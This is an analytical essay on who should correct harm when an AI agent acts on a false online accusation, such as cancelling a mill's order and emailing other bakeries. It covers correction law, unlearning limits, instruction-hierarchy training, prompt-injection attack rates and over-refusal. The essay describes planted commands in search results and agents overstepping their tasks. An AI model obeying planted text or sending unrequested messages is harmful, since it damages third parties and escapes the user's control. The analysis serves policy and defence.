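The mill will usually discover the error first, because it receives the cancellation and one of the bakeries may forward it the email. The bakery owner saw the accusation earlier but had no reason to doubt it. The deployer may have a log of everything the agent read and wrote, but the log doesn't show that the accusation is false. A correction duty therefore depends on the mill being able to reach someone who can act.

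The deployer can most easily stop the error from being repeated. The same post may have misled other users' agents, and the deployer can warn all of them at once, while the bakery owner controls only one agent. The deployer can also search saved memories for the mill's name. These memories are private notes, and an automated search would intrude less than an employee reading them.

The owner is better placed than the deployer to write to the two bakeries. The deployer can find their addresses in its log, but a message about a flour mill from an unfamiliar technology company might look like another scam. The order is between the owner and the mill, so only they can restore it.

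| Task | Source (author or forum) | Developer | Deployer | User (bakery owner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop repeating the accusation | Can delete the post, which helps future readers | Can change the model, slowly | Can warn all its agents within hours | Can stop one agent |
| Clear caches and memory | No access | Usually no access | Can search and delete | Can delete notes that the product displays |
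| Tell the recipients | Doesn't know who they are | Usually doesn't know | Has the addresses in its log | Can write to them credibly |
| Undo the cancellation | Cannot | Cannot | Can alert the owner | Can ask the mill to reinstate the order |
| Prevent a recurrence | Can correct the post | Can train models to check such claims | Can require a second source or a confirmation step | Can narrow the agent's permissions |

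### Correction duties in existing law

Several laws already require some of these tasks in other settings. Under Article 16 of the GDPR, a person can require a controller to correct inaccurate personal data "without undue delay". Article 12 gives the controller a month to report what it has done, or three months if the requests are complex or numerous. Article 19 requires the controller to pass the correction on to everyone who received the data from it, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, which is unlikely when there are only two recipients.

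Under Article 17(2), a controller that has made data public and must now erase it must also take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others processing the data that the person wants links and copies removed. This would matter if the agent had posted the accusation on a public page. Only the mill's owner could use these articles, and only if the emails named the owner.

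The US Fair Credit Reporting Act sets firm deadlines for consumer reporting agencies, which compile reports on individuals for lenders, employers and landlords. If a consumer disputes an item, the agency must investigate free of charge within 30 days, or 45 if the consumer sends more information during that time. Within five business days of receiving the dispute, it must notify whoever supplied the item. The agency must delete or correct any item it can't verify, and it can restore a deleted item only if the supplier certifies that the item is complete and accurate. If the consumer asks, the agency must also tell recent recipients of the report about the change.

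That covers every task except undoing a decision someone has already made using the report. But the Act protects individual consumers, and an agent's deployer is not normally a consumer reporting agency.

Newspaper retraction statutes give publishers an incentive to correct errors. In California, someone suing a daily or weekly news publication for libel must demand a correction in writing within 20 days of learning of the statement. If the publisher prints one about as prominently as the original within three weeks, the claimant can recover only specific financial losses. American courts have not settled whether a publisher must correct its own online article, as Volokh pointed out in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels* (2021).

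Under the US Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must tell the regulator immediately, even if nobody has complained, when it has information reasonably suggesting that a defect could create a substantial hazard. The regulator interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, and normally allows a company that is unsure up to ten working days to investigate. It can order the company to notify buyers and to repair, replace or refund the product. One false report about a mill would hardly justify a recall, but discovering that any forum post can make an agent send emails might justify something similar. The Act is about physical injury, so it would not help the mill.

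Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system undo the transaction if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. A typical case is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a site with no review page. On learning of the mistake, the individual must promptly notify the other party and follow reasonable instructions for returning or destroying anything received, and must not have benefited from it. This rule doesn't fit the bakery's mistake because it came from the bakery's own agent, so the ordinary law of mistake applies instead.

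Another part of section 10 could help businesses that agree in advance on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can disregard an error that the procedure would have caught. For instance, the mill and the bakery could agree to confirm large cancellations with a code sent to the owner's phone. If the bakery's agent skipped the code, the mill could treat the order as still in force.

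### noyb's complaints against OpenAI

In April 2024, the privacy group noyb filed its first complaint about ChatGPT under the GDPR's correction rules, on behalf of a man whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it*, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to do so. The company could filter answers about the man only by blocking all information about him.

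In the second, much more serious case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year sentence. He had committed no crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) adds that OpenAI sent Holmen a template reply when he contacted the company. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model (train it further on selected examples). noyb also asked that OpenAI restrict its use of Holmen's data during the investigation and notify everyone who had received the output.

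OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the version of ChatGPT in the complaint had since gained online search, which improves accuracy. noyb had already conceded that search might make the same story less likely to appear, but pointed out that the original conversation still existed.

Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reports that the case was with Ireland's Data Protection Commission by October 2026. The article also addresses the preliminary question of whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all, and concludes that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The answer about Holmen would presumably qualify as personal data, since it read like a biography and mixed invention with true details.

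European regulators have produced little guidance so far. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Poland ChatGPT faces complaint for alleged privacy violations* describes a Polish case in which a man named Olejnik asked OpenAI to correct errors in a biography. He says OpenAI first blocked requests mentioning him, which he had not asked for, and later told him it could not correct the errors. In May 2025, the head of the Polish data protection authority expected a decision within weeks, according to Newman's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* (2025).

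Yet in March 2026, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) still counted only one final enforcement action of this kind in Europe, a €15 million Italian fine on OpenAI. A court in Rome had just annulled that fine. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction, without examining the alleged violations.

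A settled complaint against OpenAI illustrates how long regulators can take. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of any personal data it had used for training, and complained to the Dutch regulator that October. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), the Commission first wrote to OpenAI in September 2024 and recorded a settlement in May 2025, almost two years after the original request. The dispute was about access to data, so it produced no ruling on accuracy.

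### How OpenAI handles a correction request

Canadian regulators examined correction more closely in a joint investigation of ChatGPT, which the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones published in May 2026. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026 IR 01* (2026), OpenAI first verifies that the information relates to the person complaining. It then tests whether the model produces the disputed statement and considers the circumstances, including whether the person is a public figure.

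If ChatGPT makes a wrong statement about someone, OpenAI may try to fine-tune the model. If that doesn't work, it puts the person's name or another verified detail on a blocklist, and filters stop ChatGPT from answering questions about that detail or displaying it. The regulators accepted that blocking might sometimes be the only workable alternative to correction. But someone with a common name may be unable to show that a statement is about them, and then OpenAI neither corrects nor blocks it. The regulators found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct their information in the models they investigated, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

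OpenAI can now block a single false detail about a public figure and leave the rest available. After a complaint, it can also steer the model to search the web when someone asks about the complainant. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the federal and Quebec regulators consider the correction problem conditionally resolved, though OpenAI generally disagreed with the findings.

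More web searching could make things worse for the mill, because the agent found the lie on the web. The agent would have to check an official record, but a forum post can easily rank above one in search results.

### The limits of filters, retraining and unlearning

A filter that looks for exact words would catch "convicted of fraud" but miss "found guilty of cheating customers", or the same accusation in Polish. A second language model that judges meaning would catch more rewordings, but it might also block "no court has convicted the mill of fraud", which the correction email needs. Neither filter is likely to stop another cancellation, because the agent's tool call may contain only an order number.

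Blocking a name is even cruder. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped in the middle of an answer when it reached certain names, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor. Both had publicly objected to false answers about them. Such a block affects everyone with the same name. If an agent has such a block, anybody can interrupt its work by putting the name on a web page it reads.

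Changing the model takes longer and may not succeed. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can't currently reverse a model's training to remove one piece of information, because training spreads that information's influence across billions of numerical weights. OpenAI can filter a person's verified details out of future training, but that has no effect until a new model replaces the old one.

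"Unlearning" methods adjust a trained model to suppress particular knowledge without retraining it from scratch. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the suppression survives compression that stores the model's weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the model retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after compression to four bits per weight. The methods had evidently hidden much of the knowledge without removing it.

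Model editing aims to change individual facts a model has learned. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues found that methods with reported success rates above 95% succeeded less than 40% of the time under more realistic conditions. Earlier tests fed the model parts of the correct answer while it was responding, which made the edits look more reliable than they were.

The mill's problem would remain even if these methods worked perfectly. The model didn't learn the accusation in training, so an agent running on an edited model could open the forum page and read it again. The deployer can respond more quickly with software that adds a note to the prompt whenever an agent comes across the mill's name. The note would say that the accusation is false and link to the official record. The model might ignore it, as it might ignore any other text, but the deployer can start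 adding the note on the day of the complaint.

### Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal

*Large Libel Models?*, by Eugene Volokh, proposes using libel law to make AI companies block false claims after a complaint. Volokh argues that a company might meet the "actual malice" standard if it has notice that its software is producing a particular falsehood and refuses to act. Companies would in practice need a notice-and-blocking system to avoid liability. Unlike takedown, blocking has to stop the software from generating the same claim again.

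Volokh concedes in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that such blocking would catch some legitimate statements and miss some false ones. These errors matter less under his test than under strict liability, because it is hard to call a company reckless if it has made a serious attempt to block false statements. The larger problem for agents is that blocking future statements does not reinstate an order or inform the two bakeries.

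The James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* would allow fewer claims. A complainant would have to identify the exact prompt and output, and show actual harm and an unreasonable failure to act. The claim would also require that nobody can reasonably trace the statement to a source. If the model was repeating an existing claim, the complainant would generally seek a remedy from the original speaker.

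The mill would fail on two of these points. It has the email but not the prompt, which is in the bakery owner's account. The law could solve that by letting the mill submit the email and requiring the deployer to find the prompt. The rule about existing claims is harder to defend for agents, because the author of the post can't delete the agent's notes or restore the order.

### Who should carry the duty

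The deployer can do the most, as the table shows, and the mill may find it easier to identify the deployer than the developer. But if the deployer supplies software that runs entirely on the user's computer, it may have no log and no way to stop the agent, and can then only issue an update and warn its users. If the duty depends on what a deployer can do, a company could also reduce its duties by keeping no records. The law would therefore have to require a basic log of what an agent sends and changes and, to protect users' privacy, limit how long the deployer keeps it.

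The case for having the developer correct the error is stronger when the false accusation originated in the model, as with Holmen, because one repair can then help every deployer that uses the model. But a developer usually can't see what a separate deployer's agent has sent. If the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download, it also can't recall the copies.

Placing the duty on the user makes sense for acts in the user's name. The owner can write to the mill and the other bakeries as one business to another, and leaving everything to the deployer would mean letting it send more messages from the owner's account. But the owner may not know that the emails exist, or might hesitate to write a correction that could later be used as evidence of fault. A law could say that correcting an error promptly does not prove fault. American courts already apply a similar rule to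 repairs made after an accident.

It seems best for the deployer to lead the correction. When it received the mill's complaint, the deployer would stop its agents from acting on the accusation and alert the owner. The owner would withdraw the cancellation and approve a short email to the two bakeries. If the owner didn't respond within two days, the deployer would write to the bakeries in its own name. It would also report the post to the forum and, if planted text had hijacked the agent, tell the developer how the attack worked.

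When correction takes several steps, each party may wait for another to act. The deployer should therefore remain responsible for checking that each step has happened, even when another party has to carry it out. It could still recover its costs from the developer or the user if their contracts allow it.

### False complaints about true statements

A mill that had actually been convicted could send the same complaint to hide its conviction. The deployer would be tempted to comply, since few users would notice one missing warning about one supplier. Similarly, Volokh acknowledges in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* that allowing legal claims over AI output will lead to many more claims, whether or not they are sound.

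Requiring evidence would help with accusations that someone can check. The mill could supply an official record showing no conviction, and its company registration number to prove that the complaint comes from the right business. It would have much more trouble disproving a claim that its flour is often stale. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit reporting agencies to delete whatever they can't verify, but applying that rule to AI agents would remove true warnings from witnesses who have no documents. It would be better for the agent to report that an anonymous customer made the claim and that the mill denies it. The Act sets a precedent for this by letting a consumer who loses a dispute add a short statement to the file.

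The deployer could also ask the forum to forward the complaint to the author of the post, who might have a court document or might admit to a mistake. An attacker who planted the text probably won't reply. The deployer therefore shouldn't wait for a reply before telling agents to stop cancelling orders because of the accusation, but it should give the author a chance to respond before permanently suppressing it.

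Penalties can deter some abuse. In 2023 Google sued two people, alleging that they had used fake copyright notices to get more than 100,000 web addresses removed from search results. But a penalty is useless against someone the court can't find, and it is difficult to prove that a complainant knowingly lied. Penalties should apply only to deliberate falsehoods, so that they don't deter honest complainants.

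An outsider should be able to check how companies decide on deletion requests. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it may refuse requests from public figures, whom it identifies mainly by their online presence, such as a Wikipedia page. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta did not have enough evidence to say whether this process was effective or appropriate.

### Faster deadlines for harm that is hard to reverse

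A single deadline would suit few of the five tasks. The owner can withdraw the cancellation only until the mill accepts it or sells the flour elsewhere, so even a prompt investigation that meets the GDPR's one-month limit could finish too late. Correcting a false note in memory can wait longer if no agent uses the note in the meantime.

The deployer does not need to be sure who is right before pausing an agent. Pausing is worthwhile when p × h > (1 − p) × c, where p is the probability that the complaint is correct, h is the daily harm of carrying on if it is, and c is the daily cost of a pause if it isn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that the complaint has a 30% chance of being correct, that carrying on would cost the mill €1,000 a day if it is, and that a needless pause would cost users €100 a day. The expected benefit of pausing is then €300 a day, and the expected cost is €70.

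Pausing an agent's actions by mistake usually does little harm, because users can still cancel an order themselves. Wrongly suppressing a statement may do much more, especially if it is an accusation that flour is contaminated and people would otherwise eat it. The law can therefore require a quick pause on an agent's actions and allow more time before anyone suppresses a statement. Similarly, Article 18 of the GDPR lets a person restrict the use of disputed data while the controller checks its accuracy.

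A reasonable timetable for the mill might require the deployer to pause emails and cancellations and alert the owner within 24 hours. If the mill has supplied an official record, the two bakeries should hear within another day or two, before they choose another supplier. The deployer could have 30 days to investigate more doubtful claims and clear its agents' memories, and the agents would not use the disputed notes in the meantime. Retraining a model may take months, so the developer could report its progress instead of promising a date.

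The deadline should run from when the complaint arrives at any address the company publishes. Otherwise a company could delay it by redirecting complainants, as Google did when it sent the Munich publishers from email to an online form. A small deployer may have nobody at work on a Sunday, but software could apply the initial pause automatically. The pause should expire unless a person confirms it, because otherwise a competitor could stop agents from buying the mill's flour for weeks with one false complaint.

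## How developers train caution towards outside content

A 24-hour pause limits the damage after an agent has made a mistake. Developers and deployers also try to prevent mistakes by training the model and building limits into the software around it. Much of the training teaches models to ignore instructions from strangers, which does little to stop an agent from acting on a false accusation like the one that led to the flour mill's cancelled order.

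### Training a model to rank instructions

At first, a language model learns only to predict the next token in raw text such as books and web pages. Riedl and Desai describe two further stages. The developer trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. Then a separate program scores the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This training produces strong tendencies, but the model can still get an unusual case wrong.

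In 2024, OpenAI researchers used both stages to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model OpenAI has long since replaced, to resist planted instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the deployer's standing instructions above the user's messages, and the user's messages above anything a tool returns, such as a web page. The researchers trained the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fitted the higher-ranked ones.

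The Instruction Hierarchy, a 2024 paper from OpenAI, describes training a model to follow lower-ranked instructions only when they fit with higher-ranked ones. For instructions that fit, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked ones. For web browsing, they trained a second model to insert instructions into search results, rewarding it whenever it confused the first model. They then trained the first model to give its original answer despite the inserted instructions.

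The training raised resistance to attacks by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack it had left out. Just describing the ranking in the prompt worked much less well. But the trained model did worse on two tests made up of harmless requests that the researchers had designed to look suspicious.

The method also treated every instruction on a web page as unwanted. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that some are useful, such as an instruction to click a link for a basketball score, but they left separating useful instructions from unwanted ones for later work. An agent that never follows a page's instructions can't cancel an order on a site where it has to follow the prompt "enter your order number here".

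The more recent *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a finer ranking, with five levels and therefore ten pairs of levels that can conflict. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more likely than the worse one. The new method also accounts for the seriousness of each violation, so letting a web page override a safety rule counts as a worse mistake than mishandling a conflict between lower levels. Someone still has to decide which violations are serious, and a ranking based on the developer's safety rules may give little weight to a third party's loss, such as a lost flour order.

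### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has five levels of authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable rules, the deployer's instructions (the document calls deployers "developers"), the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override. Web pages, attached files and other tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

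However, a user can give outside content some authority. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally wants it to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI therefore wants the model to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask the user about any that might be intended but could have serious side effects. In other cases, the model should make its best guess and prominently tell the user what it assumed. OpenAI adds that "a random web page should not be trusted at all" when the model decides whether an instruction is relevant.

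Under these rules, the agent should ignore planted forum text that tells it to email other bakeries, because the text has nothing to do with reviewing suppliers. It also shouldn't send the emails when there is no planted text. OpenAI gives the example of a user having trouble with a colleague. The assistant may suggest how to approach the colleague but must never contact them on its own initiative.

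OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the rule on implied authority to October 2025. The notes on the August 2026 revision list no change to the treatment of tool outputs, though they mention unspecified small edits. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 document that its models did not yet fully follow it.

Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* names three "principals" whose instructions its models are meant to follow: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. The author of a web page is none of these, so the model should take an instruction on the page into account but not treat it as an order. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. A deployer that builds an agent on a specialised model would have to find out which rules apply.

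### How often planted instructions still succeed

Developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. The following figures concern Anthropic's Claude models. VentureBeat reported results for Opus 4.6 from February 2026, in a restricted coding environment and when the model operated a graphical interface. Digital Applied (2026) took figures on coding agents from the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model that Anthropic released in June. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covers browser agents and a general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

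| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
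| Fable 5 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The setting matters a lot: Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment and failed most of the time in another. Anthropic points out that browsers are a difficult setting, partly because an attacker can misuse an agent's ability to fill in forms, click buttons and download files. In an earlier browser test, the company used an automated attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment.

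Attackers succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. In the graphical interface, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts and almost 100% after 200. The model therefore apparently resisted in about a fifth of the cases however often the attackers tried, while repeated attempts eventually succeeded in the rest. A planted post on a busy forum gets a new attempt whenever another agent opens the page.

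Models became better at resisting planted instructions during 2026, and Anthropic reports in its system card for Opus 5 that this resistance improved more than any other part of agent safety it tested. But even if the 129 test scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers also choose their targets and can study a model after its release. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Mythos 5.2 in November, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

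None of these tests penalizes a model for accepting a false statement, so an agent could score perfectly on all of them and still falsely tell the bakery owner that a court had convicted the mill.

### Harmless tasks that safeguards interrupt

A model that refuses everything would resist every attack, so developers also measure over-caution. Results vary by subject. Anthropic found that in cybersecurity coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics.

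Filters outside the model can interrupt work that the model would have continued. When Fable 5 receives a request on certain dangerous topics, its safeguards pass the request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic set these safeguards cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they intervene in under 5% of sessions on average, whether justifiably or by mistake.

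The next release made it possible to measure how much safeguards reduce the work a model completes, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that Fable's cybersecurity safeguards lowered its score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer, even though the tasks had no cybersecurity content. It adds that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A filter that hands a task to a weaker model can therefore increase the risk of a successful attack while it reduces another risk.

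These figures measure caution towards users' requests, not towards content written by strangers. To measure caution towards outside content, a tester could give agents ordinary pages with useful instructions, such as a supplier's steps for changing a delivery date, and count how many tasks they fail to finish. Repeating the test with malicious instructions planted in the same pages would show how much resistance to attacks the developer gained in return for those failures. If a developer publishes only the attack figures, deployers can't tell whether a model distinguishes good instructions from bad ones or ignores both.

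### Asking the user first

A model can learn when to ask the user for confirmation, or the deployer can build a confirmation step into its software. A trained model can take context into account, but a misleading page can also influence its decision to ask. If the deployer's software blocks every payment until the user presses a button, text on a page can't make the agent bypass that step, but the software will also block payments that nobody needed to check.

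OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree in advance on what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must ask. In one example, a user wants to book a business trip, and the assistant proposes flights, a hotel, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit, then waits for the user to approve the whole plan. Every agreement must have an end time, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. OpenAI also suggests recording the agreement in a structured form, with fields for permitted tools and maximum cost, so that software can check whether the agent has kept to it.

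Training has to discourage both risky guesses and unnecessary questions. A model can earn a perfect score by asking the user about everything if the scoring program penalises only harmful actions, and it learns to guess if the program rewards only finished tasks. OpenAI asks its models to limit irreversible harm when a user's wishes are unclear, but also to avoid trivial questions. A developer could test for both mistakes by mixing tasks where a question is necessary with tasks where it would only waste the user's time.

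Too many confirmation requests can also defeat their purpose. OpenAI warns that requests to confirm trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar warning, but neither provides data, so there is little direct evidence about AI agents. Experience with other software supports the worry. Doctors, for instance, override many of the drug-safety warnings in hospital prescribing systems, often because so many are irrelevant.

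An example, again with an invented figure, suggests why this happens. Suppose one request in 5,000 is bad. A bakery owner who receives 20 requests every working day will see about one bad request a year. Reading the other 4,999 carefully brings no benefit, and the owner cannot know which day the bad one will come. With several agents working at once, even a conscientious user may be unable to review each step.

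An agent that asks only about large cancellations and emails to new recipients might interrupt the owner twice a week, which gives the owner more reason to read each request. The owner can also judge a request better if it states the amount at stake and the agent's reason. "Cancel the €40,000 flour order because of one anonymous forum post?" lets the owner see that the agent's reasoning is weak, which "Cancel the flour order?" would not.

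Sometimes the agent can avoid the question by making an action reversible. When a user wants old promotional emails deleted, OpenAI would have the assistant suggest archiving them so that the user can recover them. The bakery's agent could have drafted the cancellation and left it unsent until the owner had read the report. This works less well for urgent tasks, since the user may miss a good price if an order is delayed.

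### False claims that contain no command

The basketball example in the 2024 paper shows the difference between distrusting commands and distrusting claims. A user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won. One search result contains a planted command to email the user's conversation history to a stranger, and another gives the score as 121–105. The trained model ignores the command and correctly reports the score, but it would presumably have reported a false score in the same way.

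Training a model to ignore commands planted in outside content may not protect it from false statements there. Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for giving the answer it would have given without the planted command, so if the rest of the page contains a lie, the target answer may contain it too. The rule in the Model Spec has a similar limit. Under it, the model treats a third party's command as information, but a false accusation is already information, so the rule does nothing to check it.

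Other parts of training do concern facts. Riedl and Desai describe honesty as one of the usual aims, meaning that a model should give accurate information, express appropriate uncertainty and avoid misleading the user. This protects the user more directly than the person the user is reading about. They also mention defamation among the harms that developers train models to avoid, but a model that refuses to write a libel for its user may still repeat one it has read.

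In its rules, OpenAI warns about spreading inaccurate and damaging information about a person, and asks models to support personal data with citations where possible. The citation rule is in a section on people's privacy, so it offers little protection to a flour mill. A citation would also show only that the forum post exists. In the August 2026 revision, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could help if a model applies this guidance to a stranger's claims as well as the user's.

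Rewarding a model for checking facts is harder than rewarding it for ignoring commands in outside content. A scoring program can check the agent's log to determine whether it sent a forbidden email. To score a factual claim, the program needs the correct answer. If it only compares the agent's report with the page the agent read, it will give full marks to a report that accurately repeats a false claim.

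Developers could instead reward habits that are visible in the log. For a serious accusation, the scoring program could check whether the agent named the kind of source, looked for an official record and reported finding none. Developers could score this without knowing whether the mill was guilty. Training seems to make agents report more honestly, at least when they describe their own work. Digital Applied reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. That test did not cover claims from strangers.

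Rewarding these habits would have side effects. An agent might count two websites as independent sources when one had copied the other. It might also attach a warning to every ordinary fact, and users would learn to skip the warnings as they learn to approve requests. Developers would do better to require more evidence as the consequences grow, so that the agent could mention an unconfirmed rumour, labelled as one, but could not cancel an order because of it.

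### Limits outside the model

The defences that depend least on the model's judgement are in the software around it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes deterministic controls, which apply a fixed rule every time, from probabilistic ones, which estimate whether something looks dangerous. Deterministic controls include running the agent in an isolated environment, restricting which files it can open, and limiting where it can send data. A deployer could also let the agent email only approved recipients. That rule would have stopped both emails about the mill, whether or not the post contained planted instructions.

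These controls need no training signal, because the software blocks the action. They fail when someone configures them badly or gives the agent a permission it doesn't need. They can also block useful content. If a deployer blocks the forum, its agents can no longer read the lie there, but they also miss any true warnings about suppliers. The same lie may also appear on another site.

Probabilistic controls include classifiers, which are programs trained on known attacks. They flag suspicious text before the model reads it or suspicious output before it leaves the system. Some also look for signs of an attack in the model's internal activity. Other tools mark outside text to help the model distinguish it from trusted instructions. All of these can miss an unfamiliar attack or flag harmless text. A classifier trained to find hidden commands would be unlikely to flag "a court convicted this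 mill of fraud", because it reads like an ordinary sentence from a news report.

A limit on cancellations would protect the mill even if every other defence failed to detect the lie. The deployer could let the agent cancel small orders but give it no way to cancel one worth €40,000. Some systems can also grant a permission for a single task and then withdraw it. The Forum notes that this makes agents less convenient for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day. A bakery that reorders flour every week would have the same problem, and its owner would be tempted to leave the permission on.

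## How each liability rule would change that caution

Adding a confirmation step or checking a second source takes the user's time and may reduce the developer's sales, while most of the benefit goes to outsiders such as the flour mill. A developer that considers only its own users will therefore train the agent to be less cautious than the mill would want. Liability can correct this by making the developer pay for harm to outsiders. But if the developer has to pay for too much of that harm, training the agent to refuse useful work may be cheaper. A small model with invented figures shows whether each rule leads to more or less caution.

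### One task, three choices

Suppose an agent reads a claim on a web page, and acting on it is worth €5 to the user. The claim is false 2% of the time, and acting on a false claim costs an affected person €400, so the expected harm is €8 per task. Checking the claim first costs the user €1 and reduces the expected harm by 85%, to €1.20. If the agent refuses to act, nobody gains or loses anything.

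When everyone's gains and losses are counted together, acting unchecked loses €3 (5 − 8), refusing yields €0, and checking yields €2.80 (5 − 1 − 1.20). Checking is best here because the harm is large. With the other figures unchanged, a check is worth its cost only if a false claim would do more than about €59 of damage. An agent should therefore check an accusation of fraud before cancelling an order, but it can suggest a café for lunch without checking the opening hours.

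For simplicity, one developer both trains the model and offers the agent. Its fees give it 20% of the user's net benefit, which is €1.00 if the agent acts without checking and €0.80 if it checks. The table subtracts the compensation that the developer would expect to pay under each rule.

| Rule | Act unchecked | Check first | Refuse | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | €1.00 | €0.80 | €0 | Act unchecked |
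| Strict liability | −€7.00 | −€0.40 | €0 | Refuse |
| Strict liability, developer keeps the whole benefit | −€3.00 | €2.80 | €0 | Check |
| Negligence, with checking as the standard of care | −€7.00 | €0.80 | €0 | Check |
| Takedown or knowledge-based rule, before any complaint | €1.00 | €0.80 | €0 | Act unchecked |

Under immunity, the developer earns 20 cents more by skipping the check, and the affected person's €400 doesn't enter its calculation. Section 230 probably doesn't cover a cancelled order, so this row fits an agent's reports and emails better than its purchases.

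Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm that gets past the check. That costs €1.20 per task, more than the €0.80 it earns, so it refuses tasks that would each have produced a combined net gain of €2.80. It would check instead if it kept more than 30% of the benefit. Charging an extra fee of just over €0.40 for the risk would also make checking profitable, and would still leave the user with almost €2.80. Strict liability is therefore most likely to cause over-caution in free products and flat-rate subscriptions, where the developer can't easily charge more for a risky task.

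Under negligence, the developer can avoid liability by checking. Affected persons bear the remaining €1.20 of harm, so someone harmed despite a proper check receives nothing. The result also depends on courts choosing a sensible standard. Suppose a court demanded a human review that cost the user €4.50 and prevented 95% of the harm. The developer would comply because it would still earn €0.10, but the total gain would fall from €2.80 to €0.10.

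### Before and after a complaint

Notice-and-takedown has the same effect as immunity until somebody complains. The developer pays nothing for the first false email or cancelled order, so it has no financial reason to prevent them.

A complaint reverses the developer's incentive, because acting on the disputed claim could now cost the developer €400 each time, while blocking it loses at most €1.00 in fees. Blocking is therefore cheaper for the developer if the complaint has more than a 1 in 400 chance of being right. It is cheaper for everyone combined only if that chance is more than 1 in 80.

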